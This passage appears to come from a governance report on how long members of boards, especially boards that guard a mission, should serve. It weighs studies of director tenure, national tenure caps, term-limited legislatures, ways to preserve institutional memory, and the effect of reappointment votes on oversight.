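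The option to explain is also less useful when nobody outside the board can act on the explanation. Shareholders can vote against a director if they find the explanation unconvincing, but on a self-perpetuating board, usually only the people who wrote it have a vote. Publishing it may still embarrass them, which was presumably the purpose of the UK charity code's provision that boards should justify reappointments beyond nine years.

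American investors have been less willing to set a cutoff. The law firm Chapman and Cutler (2015) reviewed the voting policies of large public pension funds. New York State's fund would not support proposals for age or term limits, and Florida's voted against limits on outside directors' tenure. The California teachers' fund opposed limits but wanted boards to review each director's tenure, while CalPERS, the state's public employees' fund, wanted boards to disclose a tenure policy. These policies may have changed since 2015. *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, warned in 2017 that limits force valuable directors to retire arbitrarily. The article also reports that companies disproportionately choose long-serving directors as lead independent director, the person who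 heads the outside directors. These companies evidently do not think long-serving directors have been captured by management, although a company is not a neutral judge of independence from its own management.

None of the pay studies identifies nine years as the point where directors lose their independence. Vafeas used a threshold of 20 years and Dou and colleagues used 15, while Mielcarz and Osiichuk measured the average tenure of a whole board. Most of this research appeared after the UK adopted its nine-year threshold in 2003. The UK more likely chose nine years for convenience, since it equals three terms of three years.

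One study seems to support the nine-year figure. Chief Executive's *Why 9 Years Is a Lucky Number for Board Director Tenure* describes a study of more than 2,000 boards, which found that company performance rose with the average tenure of outside directors up to a point. But on a board with steady turnover, an average tenure of nine years means that members serve for about 18, while a nine-year limit produces an average of about four and a half. Taken at face value, the finding would support a limit of about 18 years, twice the British figure. The study also measured company performance, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to independence.

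A nine-year threshold can still be a useful prompt to review a director's independence, since any such prompt needs a number. But the evidence on co-option suggests counting from when the director and the current chief executive first served together. By that count, the director on board A would have reached four years and the director on board B ten, so only the second would need an explanation.

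## Do boards with longer-serving members oversee better or worse?

Boards seem to oversee better as their members gain experience, then worse if most members stay for a very long time. In the best-known study, American companies were worth most when their outside directors had served about ten years on average, more than twice the average a nine-year limit would produce. Other research suggests that one director with 20 years' service can help a company even where a whole board of veterans does not. Few researchers have studied director tenure at nonprofits, and they measured money and efficiency more than fidelity to a mission.

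### The ten-year peak

Huang and Hilary studied 2,222 companies in the S&P 1500 between 1998 and 2010. For each company and year, they calculated the average tenure of the outside directors. The typical average was about eight years, and half of the averages fell between 5.7 and 10 years.

Their main measure of success was Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of the assets in its accounts:

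> Tobin's Q = (market value of the shares + book value of assets − book value of shareholders' equity − deferred taxes) ÷ book value of assets

Suppose a company has $100 million of assets, $60 million of book equity and no deferred taxes. If its shares are worth $133 million, its Q is 1.73, the sample average. A higher Q means investors expect the company to earn more from what it owns.

Huang and Hilary compared each company with itself at different times and related its Q to the board's average tenure a year earlier. They controlled for 23 other factors, including the size of the board, the chief executive's time in office, the company's age and debts, and how widely the directors' tenures varied. The result was a curve that rises and then falls:

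> Predicted Q = 0.028 × average tenure − 0.0014 × (average tenure)² + the effect of everything else

The curve peaks at an average tenure of ten years (0.028 ÷ (2 × 0.0014)). Adding 15 more controls, including directors' ages, hardly moved the peak. Return on assets, a measure of profit, peaked at a similar point. But the effect is small. Raising average tenure from five years to seven adds 0.022 to Q, or about 1.3 percent of its average value, and the curve is nearly flat between eight and eleven years.

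The shortfall in Q at companies with long or short average board tenure also depended on the company. Companies whose directors averaged 11 years or more had a lower Q than those in the flat part of the curve, by 0.21 where the chief executive was the founder and 0.09 where he or she was not. Companies whose directors averaged eight years or less fell short mainly when outsiders found the company hard to understand. Their Q was 0.14 lower where few stock analysts followed the company, with no clear shortfall where many did. Mixing long-serving and new members also seemed to help. Long average tenure went with a smaller loss of value on boards whose members had joined at widely different times, although the evidence was weaker when Huang and Hilary measured profit.

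Company value depends on much besides oversight, so results for particular decisions are more useful here. Huang and Hilary examined 2,884 acquisitions and found that investors reacted best to those made by boards with moderate average tenure. Four measures of financial reporting quality followed the same pattern. For example, the chance that a company would later have to correct its published accounts was lowest at an average tenure of about ten years. Decisions on pay also improved and then worsened as average tenure rose, as the previous section mentioned.

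The evidence on replacing chief executives is thinner. In *Zombie Boards*, Huang describes an earlier version of the research in which innovation and the replacement of chief executives both had a curved relationship with tenure. The published version drops both results, so they deserve less weight.

Oversight may explain only a small part of the ten-year peak. By Huang and Hilary's estimates, roughly a fifth of the link between tenure and value came through financial reporting and pay. The rest could come from better advice to management, better acquisitions or something they did not measure.

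### What a ten-year average implies for a term limit

Average tenure is about half of full service, so a peak at an average of ten years corresponds to members who stay about 20 years, not to a nine-year limit. The published curve roughly shows what different limits would imply if everyone served the full time allowed.

| Limit on total service | Average tenure | Shortfall in Q from the peak | Shortfall as a share of average Q |
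|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3 years | 0.069 | 4.0% |
| 9 years | 4.5 years | 0.042 | 2.4% |
| 12 years | 6 years | 0.022 | 1.3% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| 30 years | 15 years | 0.035 | 2.0% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the boards in the sample averaged 4.5 years or less, so the curve is least reliable in the range that common term limits would produce. Term limits were also rare among these companies, so a board with a low average may have had one because the company was young or because shareholders had just removed half the directors after a scandal. A board with a low average because of a nine-year limit may not share those problems. The study therefore doesn't support a nine-year cap, but it also doesn't prove that a cap would reduce a company's value. Huang concluded that a single rule for every company might not have the intended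 effect.

Average tenure also doesn't show how service is spread across the board. Suppose two boards each have nine outside directors. On the first, they have served 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 years. On the second, eight have served 8 years and one has served 26. Both boards average ten years, but a nine-year limit would remove five directors from the first and only one from the second.

### One veteran or a board of them

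Bonini, Deng and colleagues (2016) examined whether a single very long-serving director is worth keeping. In a draft titled *Til death do us part*, they argued that earlier studies had missed such a director's effect by averaging that person's tenure with everyone else's. They studied 2,137 companies in the S&P 1500 between 1998 and 2012, leaving out banks and utilities. Independent directors had an average tenure of 7.6 years, but the longest-serving one on each board had typically been there for almost 16 years.

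Companies did better when one independent director had served for 20 years or more. The benefit grew with that director's tenure and levelled off only after a very long time. Long average tenure among the other independent directors brought no benefit, and in some tests it was associated with worse performance. Bonini and colleagues think the veteran retains knowledge that directors who come and go more often can draw on.

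The published version, *Long-tenured independent directors and firm performance* (Bonini, Deng and colleagues, 2022), also found that companies with such a director faced fewer shareholder class-action lawsuits and fewer motions from activist investors. These are more direct measures of oversight than share prices, though shareholders may sue less because the company is doing well. The benefits were mainly at complex or mature companies, and at those that had several chief executives during the director's time on the board. Companies with entrenched managers did not benefit. These results fit the evidence on co-option, since a director who has outlasted several chief executives probably doesn't owe the seat to the current one.

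Dou, Sahgal and Zhang, whose results on pay and attendance appear in the previous section, also found that when directors with at least 15 years' service made up more of the board, the chief executive's job depended more closely on the company's performance. These companies were more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive, which is probably the hardest thing a board has to do. They were also less likely to misreport their earnings on purpose.

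*Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?*, a study of up to 3,800 American companies between 1996 and 2016, points the other way on value. It reports that a higher share of directors with more than 15 years' service was associated with a lower market value relative to book value. Both findings may be right. Long-serving directors could be good at restraining managers and still give them dated advice. That would make the accounts more honest and the company worth less. The findings on dismissal and misreporting would then matter more for a board whose main task is restraint.

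### Growing companies, and different kinds of director

If knowledge goes out of date, long service should do more harm where the business changes quickly. *Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?* tests this. Across all companies, market value rose with the average tenure of independent directors up to about eight or nine years, then declined. The decline was steeper at growing companies, whether the study identified them by heavy research spending, sales growth over one year, sales growth over three years, or how closely a company's description of its business overlapped with its rivals'. The difference was statistically significant in most of the tests.

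Tests using later share returns gave weaker support, because the extra decline at growing companies was clear for only one measure of growth. The study also cites work on groupthink by Coles and colleagues, who measured it by how long directors had served together. They found no general harm to company value, but did find harm in fast-changing industries and on small boards. These results make it plausible that directors' experience becomes outdated faster in a changing business, though they do not show how much sooner a board should bring in new directors. Because the results concern company value, they may reflect outdated advice more than weak oversight.

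Most research treats outside directors as one group. Oon and Chia (2025), in *Board of Directors' Tenure and Firm Performance*, distinguished four kinds of director at 300 of Malaysia's largest listed companies, excluding financial firms, between 2017 and 2019. They define affiliated directors as people who hold no executive job but have past or present ties to the company, such as former chief executives.

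| Type of director | Average tenure | Longer tenure and profits | Longer tenure and Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 9.7 years | Higher | Higher, but only weakly |
| Executive | 10.6 years | No clear link | No clear link |
| Independent | 8.0 years | No clear link | Lower |
| Affiliated | 7.4 years | No clear link | Lower |

In the Malaysian sample, Q was about 0.018 lower for each extra year of average tenure among independent directors, or nearly 2 percent of the sample's average. In the American data, a board averaging eight years was still on the rising side of the curve. Oon and Chia suggest that ownership explains the difference. Families or the government control many Malaysian companies, and a dominant owner can influence who becomes an independent director and who stays. A foundation that controls a company is also a dominant owner, so the Malaysian result may be relevant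 to the directors it appoints there. It is less relevant to the foundation's own trustees.

The study covers only three years and relies heavily on comparing companies, so lasting differences between them could explain some of the results. Directors' labels are also unreliable. Malaysia's governance code recommends a nine-year cap for independent directors, and Oon and Chia describe companies that seem to avoid it by moving people from executive to affiliated and then to independent seats. If the count restarts with each move, an independent director's recorded tenure can be far shorter than their time on the board. A drafter who wants a limit to work should count every year of board service, whatever the director's title.

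### Does tenure cause good results, or do good results cause tenure?

In all these studies, long tenure may be a result of good performance rather than a cause, because success can keep directors in their seats. Suppose two drug companies each have eight outside directors who joined in 2010. One company's new drug succeeds, and its shareholders leave the board alone. The other's drug fails, and in 2020 its shareholders replace half the board. The first company's directors now average ten years of service and the second's average five. A researcher who compared the two would find that longer tenure went with greater company value, even though tenure had nothing to do with whether the drug worked.

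The bias can also run the other way. Huang and Hilary point out that a struggling company may have trouble attracting new directors, so the old ones stay too long. Long tenure would then look harmful even though it was only a result of the company's troubles.

Survivorship is another problem, because the directors who stay are not a random sample of those who joined. Suppose 100 people join boards in the same year, 20 of them excellent and 80 ordinary. Fifteen years later, 10 from each group remain. Half of the veterans are excellent, compared with a fifth of those who joined, although nobody has improved. Bonini and colleagues found signs of this sorting. Directors who went on to serve a very long time were more likely than others to have graduate or Ivy League degrees, and already held more board seats when appointed.

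Because of survivorship, a term limit can harm a board even if experience doesn't improve its directors. In this example, experience has no effect, so keeping every director for 15 years would achieve nothing. But a limit would replace a group of veterans, half of whom are excellent, with new directors, of whom only a fifth are. The studies that favour veterans may therefore overstate what experience does for a typical director and still be right that losing its current veterans would hurt a board.

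Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. The simplest is to measure tenure before performance, as Huang and Hilary did, but this helps little if success lasts for years, as it does in the drug example. Comparing a company with itself over time does not remove the effect of a lucky streak either. Bonini and colleagues argued in their draft that if success kept directors in place, everyone's tenure should lengthen, but they found one director with a very long tenure among many with ordinary ones. This is some evidence against the problem, but a successful company might well keep its best director and rotate the rest.

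In the published version, Bonini and colleagues used the director's age when hired as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects length of service but should not otherwise affect the company's performance. Someone who joins at 45 can serve 20 years by age 65, while someone who joins at 62 rarely serves that long. Long-serving directors still appeared to improve performance. The weak point is the assumption that age at hire affects performance only through length of service. A director who joined at 45 is younger at every stage of service than one who joined at 62, and Masulis and colleagues found that older directors miss more meetings. Companies that recruit younger directors may also differ from others in ways that affect their results.

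Sudden deaths offer a cleaner test, because the director did not leave on account of the company's prospects. Huang and Hilary found 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, mostly from heart attacks or undisclosed causes. A death can move the board's average tenure closer to the ten-year peak or further from it. If a board of seven averages 8 years and a member with 15 years' service dies, the average falls to 6.8, further from the peak. If a board of seven averages 14 years and a member with 20 dies, it falls to 13, closer to the peak. Share prices fell by an average of 1.4 percent over three days after the 73 deaths that moved a board's average away from ten years, and rose by 1 percent after the 78 that moved it closer.

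Bonini and colleagues found that share prices fell when a long-serving independent director died. The veterans they studied generally sat with colleagues who had served far less, so losing the only veteran would usually take the board's average tenure further below ten years. Huang and Hilary also found that share prices fell in such cases. The two studies conflict only if share prices also fall when one of many veterans dies.

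The test on deaths is the best evidence that tenure itself has some effect, but it relies on how investors reacted over three days, and investors may misjudge experience. *Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?* reports that companies with the longest-serving boards later earned returns 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a month higher than those with the newest boards, after adjusting for the market or for risk. If the boards themselves caused that gap, investors had been undervaluing experience, and their reaction to a death is a poor measure of what the company lost.

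Even a sound estimate of the best tenure would be hard to act on quickly. Huang gives the example of a board whose directors average four years, with none beyond five, when the best average for that company is nine. Appointing new directors cannot close the gap because each one starts at zero. A board that is new, or has just replaced most of its members, has to wait for its average tenure to rise.

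### The evidence from nonprofits

Research on nonprofits is sparse, and much of it concerns American colleges, which are large and publish more data than most charities. Olson (2000), *Agency theory in the not-for-profit sector*, followed private colleges in the Council of Independent Colleges. A college's revenue and gift income rose after the average tenure of its trustees increased. Larger boards, more trustees with business experience, and longer service by the college's president had the same effect.

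Olson's findings favour experience, and the order of events strengthens his case. But long-serving trustees may simply be better at raising money, because they know the donors or have become donors themselves. Colleges with contented donors may also find it easier to keep their trustees. Gift income is a poor measure of whether the trustees were supervising the president. Presidents' tenure had the same effect, which suggests that stability of any kind may help to raise money.

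Harris (2011), in *University Boards and Performance*, surveyed the chief financial officers of 554 nonprofit colleges and universities and found that longer board terms went with greater organisational efficiency, a common measure for nonprofits. But longer terms don't always mean longer service. A college with six-year terms and no reappointment can have less experienced trustees than one with three-year terms and no limit. Harris used measures closer to a college's mission, such as student retention, to study who sat on the board, not the length of their terms, so her finding on terms doesn't establish that students were better served.

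In *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, O'Regan and Sharon Oster of Yale studied individual board members at New York City nonprofits rather than whole organisations. They found no systematic link between members' personal characteristics and their performance, although length of service did seem to matter. According to *Building a Better Board*, Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of the research, O'Regan and Oster used survey data from 400 organisations and treated a board as less independent if the executive director could vote or had a formal role in nominating members. The clearest result about oversight was that members of more independent boards spent more time checking finances and management. O'Regan and Oster suspect that some executive directors use their power to steer boards away from monitoring and towards fundraising.

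Research on nonprofit pay also suggests that relationships matter more than tenure. *Board Chair CEO Relation, Board Chair Characteristics, and Nonprofit Executive Compensation* (2020) reports higher executive pay where the chair and the chief executive had a relationship, but no clear link between pay and the chair's tenure. For a nonprofit that wants stronger oversight, this research supports keeping the chief executive out of nominations more than it supports any particular term limit.

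### Why company value is a poor guide to guarding a mission

A board can score worse on Tobin's Q by protecting its organisation's mission. Suppose a foundation controls a drug company and must ensure that it keeps researching a rare disease. Management proposes closing the programme, which would add $50 million to the company's value. A board that refuses has done its job, but a study based on Q would rate it below a board that agreed. Revenue and gift income have the same flaw, since college trustees who turn down a donation with improper conditions reduce both.

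Some of the other measures apply better to mission-controlling boards. Every board needs accurate information, so the findings on misreporting and corrected accounts are relevant. The findings on meeting attendance are relevant too. The findings on dismissal apply only partly. They show that boards with more veterans were readier to dismiss the chief executive when a company performed badly, but a mission-controlling board may have to remove one who is making a great deal of money by abandoning the mission.

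Mission-controlling boards also differ from company boards in ways that could change the best length of service. A self-perpetuating board has no shareholders to answer to, so it may become complacent sooner and stay that way for longer. But stock analysts do not track whether an organisation is keeping to its purpose, so board members have to find out for themselves. Huang and Hilary found that inexperience did the most harm where outside information was scarce. A board that oversees a powerful founder in a business outsiders barely understand could suffer badly from both problems, with too little experience in its early years and too much deference later.

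## What is lost when experienced members are made to leave?

When experienced members leave, a board loses knowledge that is seldom in its files, such as which of management's assurances proved worthless. The harm seems to depend on how well the board was working. When South Korea forced long-serving directors out in 2020, share prices suggested that investors expected badly governed companies to gain and well-governed ones to lose. In American state legislatures with term limits, influence moved towards governors and civil servants, who had more experience than the new legislators. When a board has few staff of its own, management is the most likely to gain influence.

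### What people know that minutes do not

Institutional memory is the knowledge, held by people and in records, of past decisions and promises and the reasons for them. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Paper Cites Benefits of Long-Tenured Independent Directors of Corporate Boards* (2017) describes how a director who remembers earlier shocks, and how the company responded, can help it through the next one. A board that guards a mission also needs to remember what management promised.

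Suppose that in 2021 a board lets management launch a product early, on condition that an outside laboratory tests it every year. Two members object that the company will drop the tests as soon as money is short. In 2024 it does. In 2027 management asks for another early launch and offers the same condition. The 2021 minutes will show the approval and the condition, but a board of newcomers may not know that the company stopped the tests, or that two members had predicted it.

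| Knowledge | What minutes can carry | What tends to leave with people |
|---|---|---|
| Why the board decided | The decision, the vote and the stated reasons | The argument that changed someone's mind, and options dropped before the meeting |
| What management promised | The exact words and the date | Assurances given in conversation |
| Which warnings proved right | The warning, if the minutes include it | The link to what happened years later |
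| Whom to ask | Names and job titles | Who gives straight answers |

Better record-keeping could preserve much of what a board loses when experienced members leave. If a warning recorded in the minutes later proves right, someone can add a note saying so. Knowing whom to ask is much harder to write down, since few boards would want to keep a list of evasive managers. Records also have an advantage over memory, because people may remember their own part in a decision too kindly.

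### Countries that capped directors' service

Many companies have lost experienced directors because of tenure limits. OECD's *The board of directors* reports a significant increase over the past decade in national rules and codes that limit how long independent directors may serve. These limits are useful evidence because the directors leave on a date set by law, whether or not their company is in trouble.

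| Place | Cap | When directors had to leave | How they can stay or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 years at one company, 9 in a business group | From March 2020, as their terms ended | Not as outside directors |
| India | Two five-year terms in a row, counted from 2014 | By 31 March 2024 for the longest-serving | After a cooling-off period, or in another role |
| Singapore | 9 years | After annual meetings for the 2023 financial year | At once, as non-independent directors |
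| Hong Kong | 9 years | In two stages, from July 2028 and July 2031 | At once as non-executives, or as independent directors after 3 years |

The best evidence on what happened next comes from South Korea. Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of voting records appeared earlier, also studied share prices at 1,839 companies, about a third of which had a director over the new limit. Their estimates imply that when the government published the final rule in January 2020, share prices rose about 8 percent at companies with such directors and the lowest governance rating, and fell about 7 percent at those with the highest rating. The 7 percent is only a rough estimate, because it comes from fitting a straight line through the ratings and the best-rated companies had few long-serving directors. Still, it suggests that investors thought experienced directors were worth keeping where a board was doing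 its job.

The replacements voted against management in 0.177 percent of cases, compared with 0.054 percent for the directors who left. These rates are based on only about 14 dissenting votes by the replacements and about ten by the directors who left. The replacements also voted in later years, and dissent rose sharply in 2021 among both first-term and second-term directors, so something other than the change of directors may have caused part of the increase.

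Some Korean companies found ways to keep long-serving directors. Some kept audit committee members on under a holdover rule, while others lengthened directors' terms from two years to three or did not count years served at a company from which they had split. Share prices fell heavily when companies extended a long-serving director's term, but only six companies did so.

Korean business groups complain that the six-year cap on tenure stops outside directors from building up expertise. Choi reports in *Tenure of Outside Directors in Korean Large Corporations* that average tenure at major companies is about two and a half years, roughly half the figure in advanced markets such as the United States. A six-year cap implies an average of about three years, so the Korean figure is unsurprising, and it does not show whether oversight suffered.

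### India's directors leave together

India adopted its tenure cap in 2013, after an accounting scandal at Satyam Computers. According to Deccan Herald's *Independent directors still going strong*, an immediate ten-year limit would have affected one in five directorships at 660 listed companies. Instead, the law did not count service before 2014. This spared companies a sudden loss of directors, but it gave every sitting director the same starting date, so many would reach the limit together ten years later.

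*Preparing for the great refresh* (2022), by IiAS, an Indian firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, warned that companies whose independent directors all retired at once would have "very little institutional memory". Some companies spread the departures out. IiAS's *The 2024 board refresh* found that 198 of the 500 companies in a broad share index still had an independent director with at least ten years' service in March 2023, down from 253 two years earlier. Even so, Kurup (2024) reported that 900 listed companies were looking for nearly 2,000 independent directors that year. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Deciphering the Indian Boardroom* (2025) found that average board size at the top 200 companies dipped to 9.8 in 2024 and recovered to 10.2 in 2025, so some seats probably stayed empty for a while.

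Some companies filled vacancies with people who had ties to the company, its business group or the departing director. Rediff's *Companies finding innovative ways to rotate independent directors* (2024) describes an IiAS analysis that found about a dozen sons who had taken over their fathers' seats as independent directors. At least four long-serving directors had moved to another company in the same business group. Some companies appointed former employees, while others seemed to reserve a seat for a particular law or audit firm. These cases are few compared with the number of vacancies, so they show how companies got around the rule but not how often they did so. Such appointments may also have preserved some memory, since a son can ask his father about past decisions. But IiAS objected that they defeated the purpose of rotation, which was independence.

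IiAS's *Independent Director Rotation* (2024) also raised the possibility that some boards would come to rely more on the promoter group (the family or other owners who control the company). A mission-controlling board should fear this outcome most, but IiAS was writing before the new boards had much of a record.

### Singapore and Hong Kong let people stay under another title

Singapore tried a softer rule first. From January 2022, a director with more than nine years' service could still count as independent only by winning two separate shareholder votes. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, the exchange's regulator complained that it had expected companies to use this option sparingly, but they had used it for 70 percent of the 391 seats held by long-serving directors and up for re-election. Governance for Stakeholders' *Nine year rule for IDs a necessary but small step* (2023) mentions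 one Singapore director with 45 years' service. The regulator abolished the votes in January 2023 and imposed a fixed limit.

By then 462 of 2,209 independent directors (20.9 percent) had passed nine years, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Corporate governance trends in Singapore and Malaysia*. They did not all have to leave, because they could stay on the board as non-independent directors (Singapore Institute of Directors, *Companies may scramble to replace 462 independent directors by 2024 deadline*, 2023). A company that chose this kept the director's knowledge, along with the director's vote and friendships.

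The rule's effect on recruitment is hard to isolate. The Centre for Investor Protection, NUS Business School (2026), counted 334 appointments of independent directors in 2021, 235 in 2022 and 1,565 over the five years to 2025. The average for 2023 to 2025, after the fixed limit took effect, was therefore 332 a year, almost the same as in 2021. But 2021 may have been unusually busy because companies were preparing for the softer rule. Egon Zehnder's *Beyond Compliance, Toward Conviction* (2026) reports a surge of first-time directors, so some boards gained people who were new to being directors as well as to the company.

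Hong Kong's cap is too recent to have shown any effects. HKEX's *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* (2024) records that only 51 percent of respondents supported it. Several companies warned that new directors would oversee management less effectively until they had settled in, and that boards with mostly long-serving directors would lose several at once. The exchange responded by doubling the transition from three years to six. By mid-2028, long-serving directors must no longer be a majority of a board's independent directors, and by mid-2031 none can remain as independent directors.

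### Evidence of a cost, and of a benefit

American companies provide a clearer estimate of what a forced departure can cost. The 2002 rule on independent majorities, which Coles and colleagues used to study pay, forced some companies to replace insiders. Others could keep them by reclassifying them as independent, for example because they had stopped working for the company three years earlier. Bowen and Taillard (2025) compared the two groups in *Revisiting board independence mandates*. They found that return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at the companies that had to replace directors, relative to those that could reclassify them, which is $27 million a year on $1 billion of assets.

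Bowen and Taillard attribute the gap to lost knowledge of how the company worked, because overheads rose and labour productivity fell. They tested whether the disruption of changing directors could explain the gap and concluded that it could not. But the directors who left were insiders, such as former employees. An outside guardian would take less operational knowledge with them, and return on assets does not measure whether the new directors were better at restraining management.

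Guo, Liu and Nari Abyaneh (2025), in *The Role of Mandatory Director Retirement Policies in Corporate Governance*, found that Tobin's Q, a measure of company value, rose at American companies after they adopted age limits for independent directors, compared with similar companies that had no limits. But the companies chose these limits themselves, and those that most needed their directors' advice were less likely to adopt them. The result is good evidence that forced retirement need not be harmful, but weaker evidence for imposing it on all boards.

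### Who gained power in term-limited legislatures

None of the corporate studies measures whether management gained influence over the board. Research on American state legislatures comes closer, because it examined who gained power when experienced members left. Many states adopted legislative term limits in the early 1990s, and 15 had them by 2011, most commonly of eight years. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviewed the results.

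In states with term limits, legislators and close observers credited governors and civil servants with more influence over policy than their counterparts in other states did. Legislatures also supervised government agencies less, largely because members lacked experience. These are mostly impressions from surveys, but budget records support them. Niemi and Rulison cite Kousser and Straayer, who found from those records that legislatures had become significantly less independent in setting budgets. In an earlier survey, Carey, Niemi and Powell found signs that power had moved from the majority party's leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff.

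The effect on lobbyists was mixed. New members needed lobbyists more for information but trusted them less, and lobbyists lost the friendships they had built with powerful veterans. The laws did not become clearly better or worse. In California, bills even became broader and more complex, perhaps because members relied on experienced staff to draft them.

Term limits also changed the membership less than their supporters had hoped. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, by Carey, Niemi and colleagues, used a 2002 survey covering all 50 states and found almost no effect on the types of people who served. Many departing members stayed in politics and, like Singapore's redesignated directors, took their experience to another seat. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150 percent between 1994 and 2002, and more than 20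 members who had reached their limit in the upper house went back to the lower one.

### How far the comparison holds for a board

State legislatures employ roughly 35,000 staff for 7,382 members, or almost five per member. A board of nine may have only a secretary, who is often a company employee. A committee's staff may still remember what an agency promised after a veteran legislator leaves, but when a board loses a veteran guardian, the people who remember are usually the managers who made the promise. The shift is also likely to be larger on boards because a chief executive can usually stay for as long as the board allows, whereas nearly three-quarters of states limit their governors' terms too.

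Boards have other advantages over legislatures. A board can dismiss the chief executive, while a legislature normally cannot remove a governor over results it dislikes. Boards can also change more gradually. In 1998, 60 percent of the members of Michigan's lower house were new, whereas a well-staggered board with a six-year limit replaces a sixth of its members each year. The comparison with legislatures is closest for boards that change nearly all at once, as OpenAI's did.

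The finding that newcomers were both more suspicious of lobbyists and more dependent on them may be the most useful one for guardians. New guardians could likewise be readier to challenge management but worse at knowing when to do so. New directors in Korea dissented more, which is consistent with a greater readiness to challenge management, but we can't tell from this whether they objected to the right things.

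### Ways to keep the knowledge

The simplest remedy is for members' service to overlap. Suppose management makes a promise to a nine-seat board whose members each serve six years, with departures spread evenly. Of the members who heard the promise, six remain after two years, three after four years, and none after six. But everyone who joined during those six years served with someone who had heard it, and the last of them leaves almost 12 years after it was made. The board's memory can therefore last about twice as long as any member's service, provided that members talk about the past, whereas a board whose nine members all leave together loses that memory immediately.

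There is some evidence for keeping long-serving directors alongside newer ones. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Li and Wahid of American companies between 2000 and 2012. Where directors' lengths of service varied widely, the chief executive's job depended more closely on performance. Companies whose audit committees had a similar mix made fewer corrections to their accounts, and pay committees with such a mix awarded less excess pay. Well-run companies may plan their appointments better, so the mix may not fully explain these results.

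A board can use a handover period to preserve departing members' knowledge. IiAS suggested that Indian companies keep departing directors for a year or two as non-executives to guide the new board, but this could leave the old majority in control. A board could instead choose each successor six months early and let that person attend meetings without a vote. The departing member could then go over outstanding promises and past disputes with the successor and introduce them to useful people inside the company.

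Training is a weaker substitute for experience. Hong Kong will require most first-time directors to complete 24 hours of training within 18 months, and almost every term-limited legislature set up courses for new members. Niemi and Rulison judge that training and better preparation for leadership reduced the harm, but they doubt that these measures can fully replace lost time. A general course also covers only duties and procedures, while a new guardian needs to know what this particular management said three years ago.

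Legislatures also responded by hiring more experienced staff, and boards could do the same. Guardians could employ a secretary or analyst whom only they can dismiss, and who stays while members come and go. This person could keep the files, follow up on promises and know whom to call. The risk is that guardians come to depend on this person instead of on management. That is probably better, because the secretary or analyst has no decisions of their own to defend, but guardians should still read the original papers.

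The least expensive remedy is to keep a written record of the board's reasons. For each important decision, the board could record the main argument on each side, any promise from management, and how and when to check that it was kept. Once a year, members would add what had actually happened. In the earlier example, the entry for 2021 would show that the tests stopped in 2024 and that two members had foreseen it. Members may write less frankly if they expect a court to read the record, and the record is useful only if newcomers consult it. This remedy is supported more by reasoning than by trials.

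Former members can fill some of the remaining gaps as non-voting advisers. In a narrower role than the emeritus seat, they would answer sitting guardians' questions for two or three years but would not receive board papers or a standing invitation to meetings. Successors would then be less likely to defer to them, but an adviser who sees no papers cannot point out that a new proposal resembles an old mistake. Advisers may also do less good than the research favouring a single long-serving director suggests, because the directors studied still had a seat and a vote.

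## How does the prospect of reappointment affect a guardian's judgment?

People who want another term tend to work harder and take more care to please whoever decides whether they get one. American governors performed better on several economic measures when they could run again. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights criticised their own governments more once they could no longer seek a second term. On a self-perpetuating board, the other members decide, so a reappointment vote improves oversight only if they want demanding colleagues.

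### Years allowed and votes faced

How many years a member may serve in total and how often the member must win reappointment are separate choices. One six-year term and two three-year terms produce the same turnover if every member wins a second term, but only the three-year terms let someone decide halfway through whether the member stays.

| Six years on a nine-seat board | Reappointments each member must win | Years served with a reappointment still to win | Reappointment votes the board holds each year |
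|---|---|---|---|
| One six-year term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two three-year terms | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Three two-year terms | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Six one-year terms | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Turnover is the same in all four cases. Boards that debate only whether the limit should be six or nine years can miss this second choice. It matters most where terms are short, as with the one-year terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

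A reappointment vote lets a board quietly drop a poor member, and members who skip meetings know the board will have to decide whether to keep them. The vote also gives every member a reason not to annoy their fellow members or anyone those members must consult, who may include a founder or the chief executive.

Suppose nine guardians join a board, and two turn out to be idle while two others keep objecting to management's plans. Under a single six-year term, all nine stay. If they faced a reappointment vote after three years, their colleagues would drop the idle pair if they cared about oversight, or the objectors if they wanted shorter meetings. The objectors might also soften their objections before the vote, and all nine would win a second term. A board that reappoints everyone may therefore still pressure its members, and its records would not show it.

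A guardian's last term removes both the discipline and the pressure that come with seeking reappointment. That term begins after three years if guardians can serve two three-year terms, and on the first day if they can serve only one term.

### Governors who could not run again

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, separated the effect of seeking re-election from the effect of experience. They used changes in state law between 1965 and 1992, when 14 American states that had limited governors to one term began to allow two. First-term governors in these states had all won one election, but only some could run again, so a difference between them should reflect the wish for re-election. Second-term governors at the new limit and governors under the old one-term rule could not run again, so a difference between those two groups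 should reflect competence.

The study covered 1950 to 2000 and controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend, economy, and party politics. Both columns below use first-term governors who could not run again as the comparison group.

| Outcome | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not |
|---|---|---|
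| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| State borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher, but not clearly different from zero |

Governors who could not run again had a weaker incentive to perform well, but those in a second term were more competent, and the two effects were about the same size. This explained why an earlier finding, that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more, had faded over the decades. As states moved to two-term limits, more of these governors were in a second term, and their greater competence offset their weaker incentive.

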